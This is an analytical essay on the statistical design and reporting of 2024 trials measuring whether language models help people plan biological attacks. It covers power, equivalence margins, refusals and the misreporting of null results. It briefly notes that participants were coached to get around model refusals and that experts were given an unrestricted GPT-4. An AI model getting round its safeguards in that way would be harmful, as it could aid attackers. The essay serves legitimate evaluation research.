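The pooled result should change the worried reader's mind about the average effect of the two models. The result for LLM A should not change either reader's mind much. Four plans per arm provide too little information to outweigh what the readers already believed, so they started far apart and still disagree about LLM A.

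A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it can be calculated without first assigning a probability to each hypothesis. For both models pooled, RAND's data are about 3 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is half a point of uplift, and about 17 times as likely as if there is one point. For LLM A alone, the factors are only 1.2 and 2.3, and analysts usually treat anything below 3 as weak evidence. If someone initially thought that no uplift and half a point of uplift from LLM A were equally likely, the data would raise their probability of no uplift from 50% to 54%.

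These factors compare "no effect" with a single effect size. Analysts more often spread the alternative over a range of effect sizes, and the result then depends on the range they choose. A very wide range favors "no effect" because it includes huge uplifts that are inconsistent with the data.

Bayesian methods show how much of a conclusion comes from the trial and how much from the reader's prior beliefs. They also let researchers use the posterior from one trial as the prior for the next, which is useful when each trial is small, but they can't make up for a shortage of data. Lakens recommends reporting Bayesian and ordinary tests side by side, because Bayesian tests measure belief and ordinary tests control how often researchers make errors.

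A Bayesian interpretation of the results for OpenAI's experts is less reassuring than the published one. If footnote C refers to the experts, a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, gives a probability of at least 95% that GPT-4 improved their accuracy and between 76% and 92% that it added more than half a point. A flat prior gives generous weight to large effects, and OpenAI may have singled out total accuracy after seeing the data, so a cautious reader would lower both figures. Even so, only a reader who already strongly doubted that GPT-4 helps experts would conclude from this trial that it probably didn't.

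## How large an increase would matter?

No one has established how large an increase in trial scores would be dangerous. RAND and OpenAI each described what would worry them, but neither set an equivalence margin, the limit below which an increase would be too small to matter. Average scores are also a poor guide to danger, because harm depends on the few people who get every step right. Under some assumptions, an increase too small for any realistic trial to detect could still mean hundreds of expected deaths a year.

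### What RAND and OpenAI offered instead of a margin

OpenAI's threshold for concern, an accuracy score of 8 out of 10, applies to a single answer and doesn't set a limit on how many more answers could reach it. For example, if 4% of experts reach 8 with the internet alone, the threshold doesn't determine whether 5% or 10% with GPT-4 would be tolerable. OpenAI didn't choose a limit. It acknowledged that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and expects the answer to change as people get easier access to technology that can turn online information into physical threats.

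Marcus calls the threshold of 8 arbitrary and says nobody knows how it relates to success in the real world. OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours, while a real group could spend much longer, work together and learn by trial and error. With those advantages, people who scored 6 in the trial might be dangerous too.

At RAND, Mouton and colleagues used a verbal definition. They asked whether models give attackers a "meaningful operational advantage", which they define in a footnote as useful information "not otherwise readily accessible". This standard concerns the novelty of the information rather than the quality of the plan. They applied it by reading the chat logs and checking whether the most troubling outputs were already available online, and found that these outputs generally were.

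By this definition, a model that raised every plan's viability score by two points would still provide no meaningful advantage if it did so by finding and organising public information. One RAND cell said its model "just saves time" and had nothing that wasn't in the literature. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats that kind of help as part of the danger, because the internet is full of contradictory information and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process.

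RAND's scoring scale might have provided a better basis for a margin. Scores of 7 and above count as "satisfactory", and the best of the 15 plans scored 5.24. RAND could have defined a meaningful uplift as a given rise in the share of plans that reach 7, although a dozen cells would provide little information about a share so close to zero.

### How a small shift in the average can multiply successes

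Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that success requires a score k standard deviations above the internet-only average. If a model raises everyone's score by d standard deviations, the share of people who succeed is

share who succeed = Φ(d − k)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table shows the result for a small and a medium uplift:

| Pass mark above the internet-only average | Internet only | With 0.2 SD uplift | With 0.5 SD uplift |
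|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 15.9% | 21.2% (1.3 times as many) | 30.9% (1.9 times) |
| 2 SD | 2.3% | 3.6% (1.6 times) | 6.7% (2.9 times) |
| 3 SD | 0.13% | 0.26% (1.9 times) | 0.62% (4.6 times) |
| 4 SD | 0.003% | 0.007% (2.3 times) | 0.023% (7.3 times) |

A given uplift multiplies the number of successes more on harder tasks, because a bell curve thins out faster further from the average, leaving many more people just below a high pass mark than above it. An uplift of 0.2 standard deviations would nearly double the number of people who pass a mark three standard deviations above the average. OpenAI's trial had only a 17% chance of detecting an uplift of that size on a single task in one of its cohorts, even before the Bonferroni correction.

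Having to pass several stages has a similar effect. Suppose 30% of people pass each of five stages with the internet alone, and an uplift of 0.2 standard deviations raises this to only 37%. If passing each stage is independent of passing the others, the share who pass all five nearly triples, from 0.30⁵ = 0.24% to 0.37⁵ = 0.7%. If the same people pass every stage, that share rises only from 30% to 37%. Real abilities probably fall between these two cases.

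A model may also change how much scores vary, which can matter more than the average. In RAND's trial, plans made with a model scored slightly lower on average but had a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 0.58 for internet-only plans. If those figures were exact and the scores followed bell curves, about 4% of plans made with a model would score above 5, eight times the 0.5% of internet-only plans. There were only four internet-only plans, so the difference in spread could easily be due to chance, but RAND's comparison of averages couldn't have detected a real difference in spread.

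A model could also raise the average without producing any more plans that could work, by turning terrible plans into mediocre ones.

### An expected-harm example

Marcus argues that in this field "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing". Expected harm is a way to put numbers on this:

extra expected deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in chance of success × deaths per success

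The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that two groups a year seriously attempt an attack, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without a model, and that a success kills a million people. The expected toll is 2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year. This is an average over many possible futures, since in most years nobody would die. The next table shows what happens if a model improves the attackers' chances:

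| Chance of success with the model | Extra expected deaths per year | Equivalent uplift in average score | Chance that a trial with 25 people per arm detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 1,000 | 400 | 0.05 SD | 7% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.21 SD | 18% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.51 SD | 56% |

The last column assumes one uncorrected, one-sided test. In the first row, the model causes 400 expected deaths a year, but the test would produce a significant result only 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a useless model. Detecting this effect with 80% power would take about 4,200 people per arm. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the trial measures exactly the abilities an attacker needs.

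Reversing the formula gives a margin. If a government would accept at most 100 extra expected deaths a year, the chance of success could rise by no more than 100 / (2 × 1,000,000), or 1 in 20,000. That corresponds to an uplift of about 0.015 standard deviations, and a trial would need nearly 60,000 people per arm to have a good chance of excluding it. A margin based strictly on expected harm may therefore be impossible to test. Anyone who sets a larger margin has to either accept more expected harm, perhaps because of the model's benefits, or rely on other evidence that the harm is unlikely.

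The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If serious attempts happened once a century instead of twice a year, the 400 extra deaths would fall to two.

### Estimates from forecasters

Several groups have tried to use more realistic inputs. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, combines historical cases with expert judgment. It considers an AI system that lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a certain class of pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. Such a system might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

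An increase of 10 percentage points is well within the uncertainty of the 2024 trials. On OpenAI's formulation task, the confidence interval for the change in experts' pass rate ran from −6 to +31 points. Passing a research task is much easier than making a pathogen, so a 10-point rise in the pass rate isn't equivalent to a 10-point rise in the chance of making a pathogen, but a trial of that size couldn't exclude either.

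In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, connected the result of a trial directly to estimates of risk. They surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of people without them completed three core tasks. They then asked the respondents to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with a model and 5% without. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the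 respondents' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

GovAI's estimate implies about four times as much added risk per percentage point of uplift as this one, partly because it also assumes help with planning. Individual forecasters disagreed far more. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak risk estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Two careful people could therefore calculate very different margins from the same formula.

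### What if laboratory work is the bottleneck?

The main objection to these calculations is that planning may not be the step that stops attackers. Peppin and colleagues point out that gathering information is only an early step, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They found no empirical study connecting better access to information with success at the later steps.

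History gives this view some support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and those attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. They also cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI reasoned that since dangerous information is already easy to find online and bioterrorism is still rare, something else, such as a lack of laboratory access, is probably holding attackers back.

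Better planning can increase risk even when laboratory work is the bottleneck. If success requires both a good plan and good laboratory work, and the two are unrelated, doubling the share of attackers with good plans doubles the number who succeed. Harder laboratory work lowers the total risk but doesn't change the proportion by which the model increases it.

The objection is stronger if the people who can do the laboratory work can already plan. In a group of 1,000 would-be attackers, 10 might have the practical skills, and a model might double the number with good plans from 100 to 200. If planning and practical skill are unrelated, the number with both rises from about 1 to 2. But if 9 of the 10 skilled people could already plan well, it rises only from 9 to 10, or by 11%. Most of the people the model helps would still fail in the laboratory. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues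 seem to have taken an intermediate view of laboratory skill itself, since they expected a fivefold uplift to increase the risk, but by much less than fivefold.

Anthropic replies that the physical barriers are getting lower, because genetic material is cheaper to order and standard kits have made laboratory work easier. In its 2024 pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, including those who had only the internet, which suggested that unwritten practical knowledge may matter less than many experts think. But Hong and colleagues' trial was much larger and so provides better evidence, and its low success rates suggest that laboratory work is still a serious obstacle for novices.

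### Amazon's 10% rule

The study by Gupta and colleagues for Amazon did have an explicit rule for how large a gain matters. Its participants planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject, and they worked in three groups:

| Group | People | First day | Second day |
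|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | 49 | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

The 49 plans written from scratch with the model can be compared with the 90 first-day plans written without it, and the crossover group's plans can be compared before and after revision. Technical and operational experts, who didn't know which plans had involved the model, rated each stage on 11-point scales or as a percentage chance of success, and rated each plan as a whole.

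Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" as a gain on at least one measure that was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range, or one point on an 11-point scale. Both conditions had to hold in both comparisons. Radiological plans met this definition, but biological plans did not.

How sensitive was the biology comparison? For plans written from scratch, the minimum detectable effect before correction was

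2.80 × √(1/49 + 1/90) = 0.50 standard deviations

which is better than the 0.81 for one of OpenAI's cohorts on the same kind of two-sided test. Gupta and colleagues don't state how many tests they corrected for. Their biology plans had five graded stages and 29 measures in all, and correcting for 29 tests would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 0.7.

Requiring a large gain in both comparisons made the rule even harder to meet. If the true gain were exactly one point in each comparison, each would fall short half the time. Both would reach one point about a quarter of the time if they were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because they share the crossover group's first-day plans. Attackers, however, need only one of the two kinds of help. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a model can help with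 one kind of planning and hinder the other.

The design made uplift easier to find because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement on the second day could therefore also have come from four more hours of work.

For some measures, the 10% condition was impossible to meet. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the gain could not have exceeded 2.6 percentage points, less than the 10 required. Even a model that doubled the estimated chance from 1.3% to 2.6% would have failed. The same experts put the chance of successfully delivering a weapon at 7%, which was also too low to allow a 10-point gain.

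Elsewhere in the study, Gupta and colleagues used a much lower threshold, 4%, to judge whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. They compared the estimated chance of mass casualties with the record of past biological plots. A model that raised the chance from 1% to 5% would cross this threshold, but the increase would not count as material uplift on the same measure. A fixed share of the scale may be a reasonable threshold for accuracy scores, but it works badly for rare outcomes, where a small absolute rise can be a large multiple of the original risk.

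### Failing the rule is not equivalence

The biology results didn't meet the rule, but this doesn't prove that the model's uplift was below 10% of the scale. To prove that, the upper end of the confidence interval would have to be below 10% on every relevant measure, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

For example, suppose that scores on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of two points and that plans written from scratch with the model average 0.9 points higher. The standard error is 0.36 points, so the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.5. The observed gain is below the one-point limit for material uplift, but the data are compatible with a true gain well above it. The observed gain would have to be about 0.4 or lower to show that the true gain was less than a point. An observed gain between 0.4 and 1 would fall short of the limit without showing that the uplift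 was small.

A developer can instead require protection until it has ruled out a dangerous uplift. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards that it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The safeguards were meant for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule it out. Under Amazon's rule, an inconclusive result like this would count as no material uplift.

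"Significantly help" still doesn't specify how large an increase would matter. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic later judged that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 model had crossed the threshold for helping with known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections for both. The post proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. An uplift trial could test for such a level only if someone first decided how large a reduction would count.

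## Could the tasks and scores have shown an effect at all?

Neither trial showed that its tasks and scores could detect help already known to work. In RAND's trial, one of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. In OpenAI's, some people with access to GPT-4 never used it, and the scoring rule discarded some of what participants got right. Adding participants would not have fixed these problems, which shrink the measured difference between groups. It would only have made the estimate of that smaller difference more precise.

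### Assay sensitivity

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected its effect. A power calculation doesn't show which, because it assumes that people receive the treatment and that the score responds to it.

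Trials often cannot detect an effect even when one exists. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and angina among the conditions in which drugs known to work do not consistently beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials. Finding a difference shows that a trial was sensitive enough to detect one, but a null result does not show this.

The causes listed in the guideline include patients who don't take the drug and patients who would have recovered without it. The counterparts in an uplift trial are participants who don't use the model and tasks that people can already do with a search engine.

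A company trying to prove that its drug works has good reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes would hide the effect. The FDA warns that this incentive is weaker when the aim is to show no difference, and an AI developer testing its own model for danger is in that position. OpenAI did take precautions, such as training participants to use language models and giving the experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse.

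### Refusals

RAND gave every cell a two-page introduction to AI assistants, including advice on getting around refusals, but LLM A still refused many detailed questions. The cell working on scenario 3 told RAND that it "defaulted to using Google instead", and the cell on scenario 2 had more success with the internet than with the model. Mouton and colleagues think the refusals probably explain why LLM A's cells scored about the same as internet-only cells. If so, the trial was partly comparing cells that relied on the internet with other cells that did the same.

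LLM B was more willing to answer, but it gave useful information in small pieces, and its users spent time checking its answers. The LLM B cell on scenario 1 said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve, so a team's satisfaction with a model is poor evidence that the model helped.

Refusals are not a flaw in a test of the products available in summer 2023, because they are part of the product. But Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' "capability frontier", and refusals can't support a claim about capability, because a model may refuse a question it could answer well. They acknowledge that RAND did not test models without guardrails. Marcus noted that guardrails are easy to remove from open-source models, and that nobody knew whether the resulting models would be more useful to attackers.

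In OpenAI's trial, the text search described earlier found about ten times as many refusals among students, who had the standard GPT-4, as among experts. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, and found a smaller gap, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. Each model arm had 25 people answering five tasks, so these are about 22% and 14% of responses. The experts may have had more trouble using the model than the text search suggests, although these counts don't separate refusals from technical errors.

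### How partial use shrinks the average

The library from the first section shows why recruiting more people doesn't help. Suppose its chatbot adds 14 points to the report of anyone who gets full use of it. Of the 32 volunteers in the chatbot arm, 12 get full use, 8 meet so many refusals that they gain only half as much, and 12 never open it. The average gain is

(12 × 14 + 8 × 7 + 12 × 0) / 32 = 7 points

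The trial's power falls from 80% to 29%. Having 128 people per arm would restore it to 80%, but the expected gap would still be 7 points. With 512 per arm, the 90% confidence interval would typically run from about 5 to 9 points. Because that whole range is below the library's 10-point margin, the library would conclude that the chatbot makes too little difference to matter, even though it adds 14 points for people who fully use it.

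An analyst who knows how much of the treatment people received can reverse the calculation by dividing the average gain by the share of the full benefit delivered. Here that share is one half, which gives back 14 points. This method assumes that access does nothing for people who don't use the model. If a fifth of OpenAI's experts with GPT-4 had never used it, the upper limit on the uplift for those who did would be a quarter higher than the limit for the whole arm. OpenAI published histograms of model use, but reported in the text only that "a small but significant fraction" of people either never used the model or relied on it exclusively.

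People who do use a model may not get the best out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.49 out of 1 and the novices with models scored 0.25. Very few of the experts in OpenAI's trial used language models regularly outside it, while about half of the students used them every day. OpenAI found no effect of experience on accuracy, though it had too few people at each level to be sure.

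### Floor effects and scoring rules

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to the bottom, with or without help. A model could then make very bad answers somewhat better without changing the scores much.

On RAND's scale, all the plans were between "untenable" and "problematic", and the twelve in the main comparison scored from 2.0 to 5.1 out of 9. The scores varied and had plenty of room to rise, so this is not a floor effect in the strict sense. The scale also seems able to register large differences, judging by the spread of scores in RAND's extra cells. In each arm, the scenario that the adjudicators considered biologically easiest received the highest biology score or tied for it, but this is a weak check because the same people judged both the difficulty and the plans.

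RAND's way of combining scores could still hide some kinds of help. The viability score is the geometric mean of a plan's biology and operations scores, so the lower score has more influence. LLM A's plan for scenario 3 scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37. One more point for operations would have raised viability by only 0.25, while one more point for biology would have raised it by 0.81. The rule reflects an attack's need for both, but a model that improved only the stronger half of a plan would appear to do very little.

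A single score also doesn't show why a plan failed. Walsh suggested comparing the plans' contents, because the plans may have had different weaknesses even though none was likely to succeed. For the same reason, Mouton and colleagues proposed dividing the two broad criteria into narrower ones.

OpenAI's accuracy rule, which gave no credit for later steps after an early miss, could create a floor effect by itself. Imagine a task with ten steps, where people get each step right 60% of the time with the internet alone and 70% of the time with a model:

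| Scoring rule | Average, internet only | Average with model | Standardised effect | Power with 25 per arm, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for every correct step | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | about 75% |
| Credit stops at the first miss | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.35 | about 33% |

Under the second rule, 64% of people in the internet-only arm would score 0 or 1, and the trial would need nearly four times as many participants for the same power. The example assumes that success on each step is independent of the others. It also probably overstates the loss of power, because OpenAI applied the rule separately within each section of a task. The second rule could increase the measured uplift if the model mainly helped at the start. Raising success on the first step alone from 60% to 90% would add 0.3 points under the first rule and 0.7 under the second.

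Scores of 9 and 10 were rare outside the ideation task, so average accuracy had room to rise. Innovation scores may have been low because, as OpenAI suggested, well-known techniques were enough for the tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can help people find new methods.

Inconsistent grading adds measurement noise, which widens the confidence interval but doesn't shrink the average difference. This noise makes an equivalence test harder to pass, though more participants can compensate for it. Partial use and floor effects shrink the difference itself, which can make the test easier to pass even when there is a real effect. The FDA also distinguishes errors that add variance from errors that reduce the observed difference.

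The laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier shows how much the choice of score can matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that so few people completed the whole workflow that comparing completion rates had little power. They also counted how many people reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the arm with language models was ahead on 21. The steps are not independent, because the same people attempted all of them and later steps depended on earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. This is modest evidence of uplift that the completion rates alone did not show.

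### Neither trial had a positive control

Drug researchers often test assay sensitivity directly by adding a positive control, a group that receives a treatment already known to work. If the trial detects that treatment's effect but not the new drug's, the null result is informative. If it detects neither, the trial may have been unable to detect an effect.

The FDA applies this reasoning to safety as well. A company that wants to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does, called a positive control, to prove that the trial would have detected the effect. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) describes this method in trials of drugs that might disturb the heart's electrical rhythm. It explains that a new type of heart recorder largely replaced older machines in these trials without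 formal validation, because it had performed well in trials with a positive control.

In an uplift trial, the positive control could be a third group given help from a human specialist or a folder of the most useful references. Neither RAND nor OpenAI included such a group. Under the guideline, a record of similar trials that reliably detected real effects would also suffice, but no such record existed in January 2024. OpenAI knew of only one earlier comparison between a language model and existing resources, RAND's.

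Mouton and colleagues suggested that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study's design may have prevented realistic plans. They wrote that either problem could produce a null result "regardless of the existence of an LLM threat capability".

OpenAI's results for experts are a partial exception. Footnote C gives some reason to believe that the gain in total accuracy was real, in which case the trial found uplift and was therefore sensitive enough to detect it. If the gain was due to chance, there is no evidence that the trial could have detected uplift.

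### Experts and students as a substitute

Some commentators also checked OpenAI's trial by comparing experts with doctorates to students when both had only the internet. The experts should do much better if the tasks measure knowledge that matters for building a weapon, but the commentators saw no large gap.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 brought students up to the level of internet-only experts on two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation. The students gained an average of 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points in total. Unless GPT-4 clearly lowered their scores on other tasks, the experts' lead on these two can't have averaged much more than 0.6 points.

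A gap that small would limit what the trial could show about the most common worry, that language models give amateurs expert knowledge. A model that gave students exactly that would have raised their scores on those tasks by only about 0.6 points, and the trial may have needed an effect of about 2 points to have good power on a single task.

There are other explanations, however. The students were unusually experienced, so OpenAI avoided drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. A doctorate in biology may also be of little use for these tasks, if they require either a rarer specialism or just skill at searching. The comparison is also imprecise, like the rest of the trial. With 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap extends almost 0.6 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the real gap could be large even if the observed gap is small.

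Later tests have separated experts from novices more clearly. On a virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored 0.051 out of 1, experts 0.222, and novices with language models 0.277. The test therefore detected both expertise and uplift from language models. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so their score may understate their ability.

The same study shows how a task can conceal uplift. On one long virology task, novices scored 0.58 without language models and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If this had been the only task, the models would have appeared to provide no uplift.

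### Bias towards zero and limits on scope

Some of these problems make the measured uplift too small even for the people and models in the trial. Other limitations leave the measurement intact but restrict what it applies to:

| Feature | Trial | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Some people never used the model | OpenAI | Understates the benefit of using it |
| Refusals | RAND, OpenAI's students | Understate what the model could do, but not what the safeguarded product did |
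| No credit after an early miss | OpenAI | Can shrink the standardised effect |
| GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools | OpenAI | Results don't cover models with tools |
| People worked alone for up to five hours | OpenAI | Results don't cover groups or long projects |
| No dark web, print or foreign-language sources | RAND | Results don't cover attackers who use them |
| No laboratory work | Both | Results cover only information and planning |

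A reader can allow for limited scope by stating the conclusion narrowly, for example as a finding about people working alone with a 2023 model. But narrower wording doesn't correct a bias towards zero. Such a bias makes the upper limits calculated earlier too low for what the models could contribute.

Some features of OpenAI's trial may have exaggerated uplift. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that was not available to the public, so their gain may be larger than the released version would have given them. People also wrote longer answers with GPT-4, which may have inflated their completeness scores.

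## How were the null results reported and combined?

Claims about the two trials grew stronger as people repeated them. RAND's newsletter and press release left out most of the uncertainty in its report, and some journalists reported OpenAI's inconclusive result as a finding of low risk. Policy writers then cited both trials as evidence that fears about AI and bioweapons had been exaggerated. Later reviewers counted the trials as null results that agreed with each other, which is a poor way to combine small studies. If four trials each have a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the most likely outcome is that one detects it and three miss it.

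### From RAND's data to its headline

In their RAND report, Mouton and colleagues draw both a cautious and a bold conclusion from the same data. They write in the final paragraph that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but their first key finding is that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier".

Mouton and colleagues took the idea of a frontier from a study of consultants. Consultants with a language model produced work of more than 40% higher quality than a control group on tasks within the frontier, but were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on tasks outside it. RAND's confidence interval runs from −1.25 to +0.80 viability points, which includes both a loss and a gain, so we can't tell from the scores which side of the frontier attack planning is on. Mouton and colleagues also relied on the chat logs,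 in which they found no critical information that gave the cells with a model a meaningful benefit, but LLM A's refusals limit what we can learn from its logs.

The abstract, the newsletter and the press release each put the result differently:

| Where the claim appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Report, results | Plans were "statistically indistinguishable" |
| Report, key findings | Planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier" |
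| Abstract | Models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack" |
| Newsletter | Models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" |
| Press release | Models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" |

RAND's abstract is defensible if readers know how coarse the measurement was, but RAND's newsletter doesn't mention measurement. The press release, which Walsh quotes, also goes from discussing the planning of an attack to discussing the risk of one. Walsh thought this might overstate the results, because the trial tested only whether people could write a plan.

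The newsletter and DailyAI, a news site, kept only the caveat about future models. The newsletter says that research should continue as the technology evolves, and DailyAI quotes Mouton saying that later models might be able to close the knowledge gap. Neither mentions that the trial might have missed an effect of the models it did test. DailyAI also said that ChatGPT "isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although RAND never named the models it tested.

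### From "mild uplift" to low risk

OpenAI was more careful, but its summary was easy to misread. In it, OpenAI said that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". This wording confuses the size of an effect with the strength of the evidence for it. With enough participants, the same gain of 0.88 points would have been conclusive. Further down, OpenAI interpreted its results to mean that the unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

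VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had concluded that current models do "not pose a substantial risk" of enabling biological threats, but OpenAI's publication contains no such conclusion. The article also said that the only significant improvement from GPT-4 was in the students' accuracy. None of the results was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the experts gained more than the students.

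Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* gave the actual gains, but as increases of 8.8% for experts and 2.5% for students. Those percentages are the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points divided by the 10-point maximum, not relative improvements. If the internet-only experts had averaged 4 out of 10, for example, a gain of 0.88 would be a 22% improvement. The article also implied that everyone with GPT-4 had the version that didn't refuse, but the students had the standard one.

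VentureBeat called OpenAI's study consistent with RAND's. OpenAI thought the two had reached different conclusions, and suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks might explain why. RAND's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the results differ. It is −0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +1.1, which includes almost any effect OpenAI might have found.

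### How policy papers used the trials

*Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a white paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), was one of the first official documents to use RAND's result. It says that language models currently "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", citing RAND's report and a magazine article. RAND had used "significant" in the statistical sense, but most readers of a policy paper will take it to mean "important".

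The white paper mainly argues that models offer no information beyond what is already online. Its table of risks lists none "of concern currently" for experts using language models, though experts gained the most in OpenAI's trial, which the paper doesn't cite. It also acknowledges that few empirical studies have measured the risk. The commission's staff wrote the paper, which ends with a note that its content doesn't necessarily represent the commission's official position.

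Others left out that note when they cited the paper. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, presents the sentence as the commission's assessment and omits "at this time". It says that OpenAI's study supports the assessment but doesn't mention that OpenAI called its result inconclusive. ITIF concludes that experts have changed their minds, that early regulatory proposals would have stifled innovation, and that banning open-source models would have been "a severe overreaction".

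The trials are weak evidence against such a ban, though there may be good arguments against it. ITIF cites three documents that seem to agree, but one of them, the commission's paper, relied on RAND's trial and adds no new data. Neither trial tested an open-source model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's unrestricted GPT-4 came closest, and the experts who used it had the largest gains.

The US government's main report on the subject recommended a similar policy for a different reason. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download. It considered whether they would make it easier for non-experts to design or obtain biological weapons, among other dangers. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting the models then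 available. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the report said that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult" and favoured collecting more evidence. NTIA therefore didn't need to claim that the added risk was small, and its reasoning doesn't depend on the 2024 trials having settled anything.

In March 2024, between the commission's paper and ITIF's, Walsh warned that neither trial should be considered conclusive and recommended using them mainly to design better studies. He also pointed out that AI companies appear to have a conflict of interest if they pay for their own studies, while non-profits and universities may not get access to unreleased or modified models like the one OpenAI gave its experts.

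### The other developer trials of 2024

Anthropic and Meta also reported uplift trials in 2024, but published much less about them. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 reported "minor uplift". According to Peppin and colleagues, the card didn't specify the sample size or the participants' expertise, and left the statistical significance unclear. Without those details, "minor" could describe a precise estimate of a small effect or a noisy estimate of a large one.

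Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which pairs of people with low or moderate skills spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of releasing the model to be low. Meta says it ran a pilot study and a power analysis to make sure the sample was large enough, but it gives neither the number of teams nor the size of effect the trial could have detected. This is frustrating because Meta seems to have done the calculation that was missing from RAND's and OpenAI's reports.

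| Trial | Data points | Reported result | Enough detail to pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 12 teams | No significant difference | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | "At most a mild uplift" | Partly |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Not given | "Minor uplift" | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Not given | No significant uplift | No |

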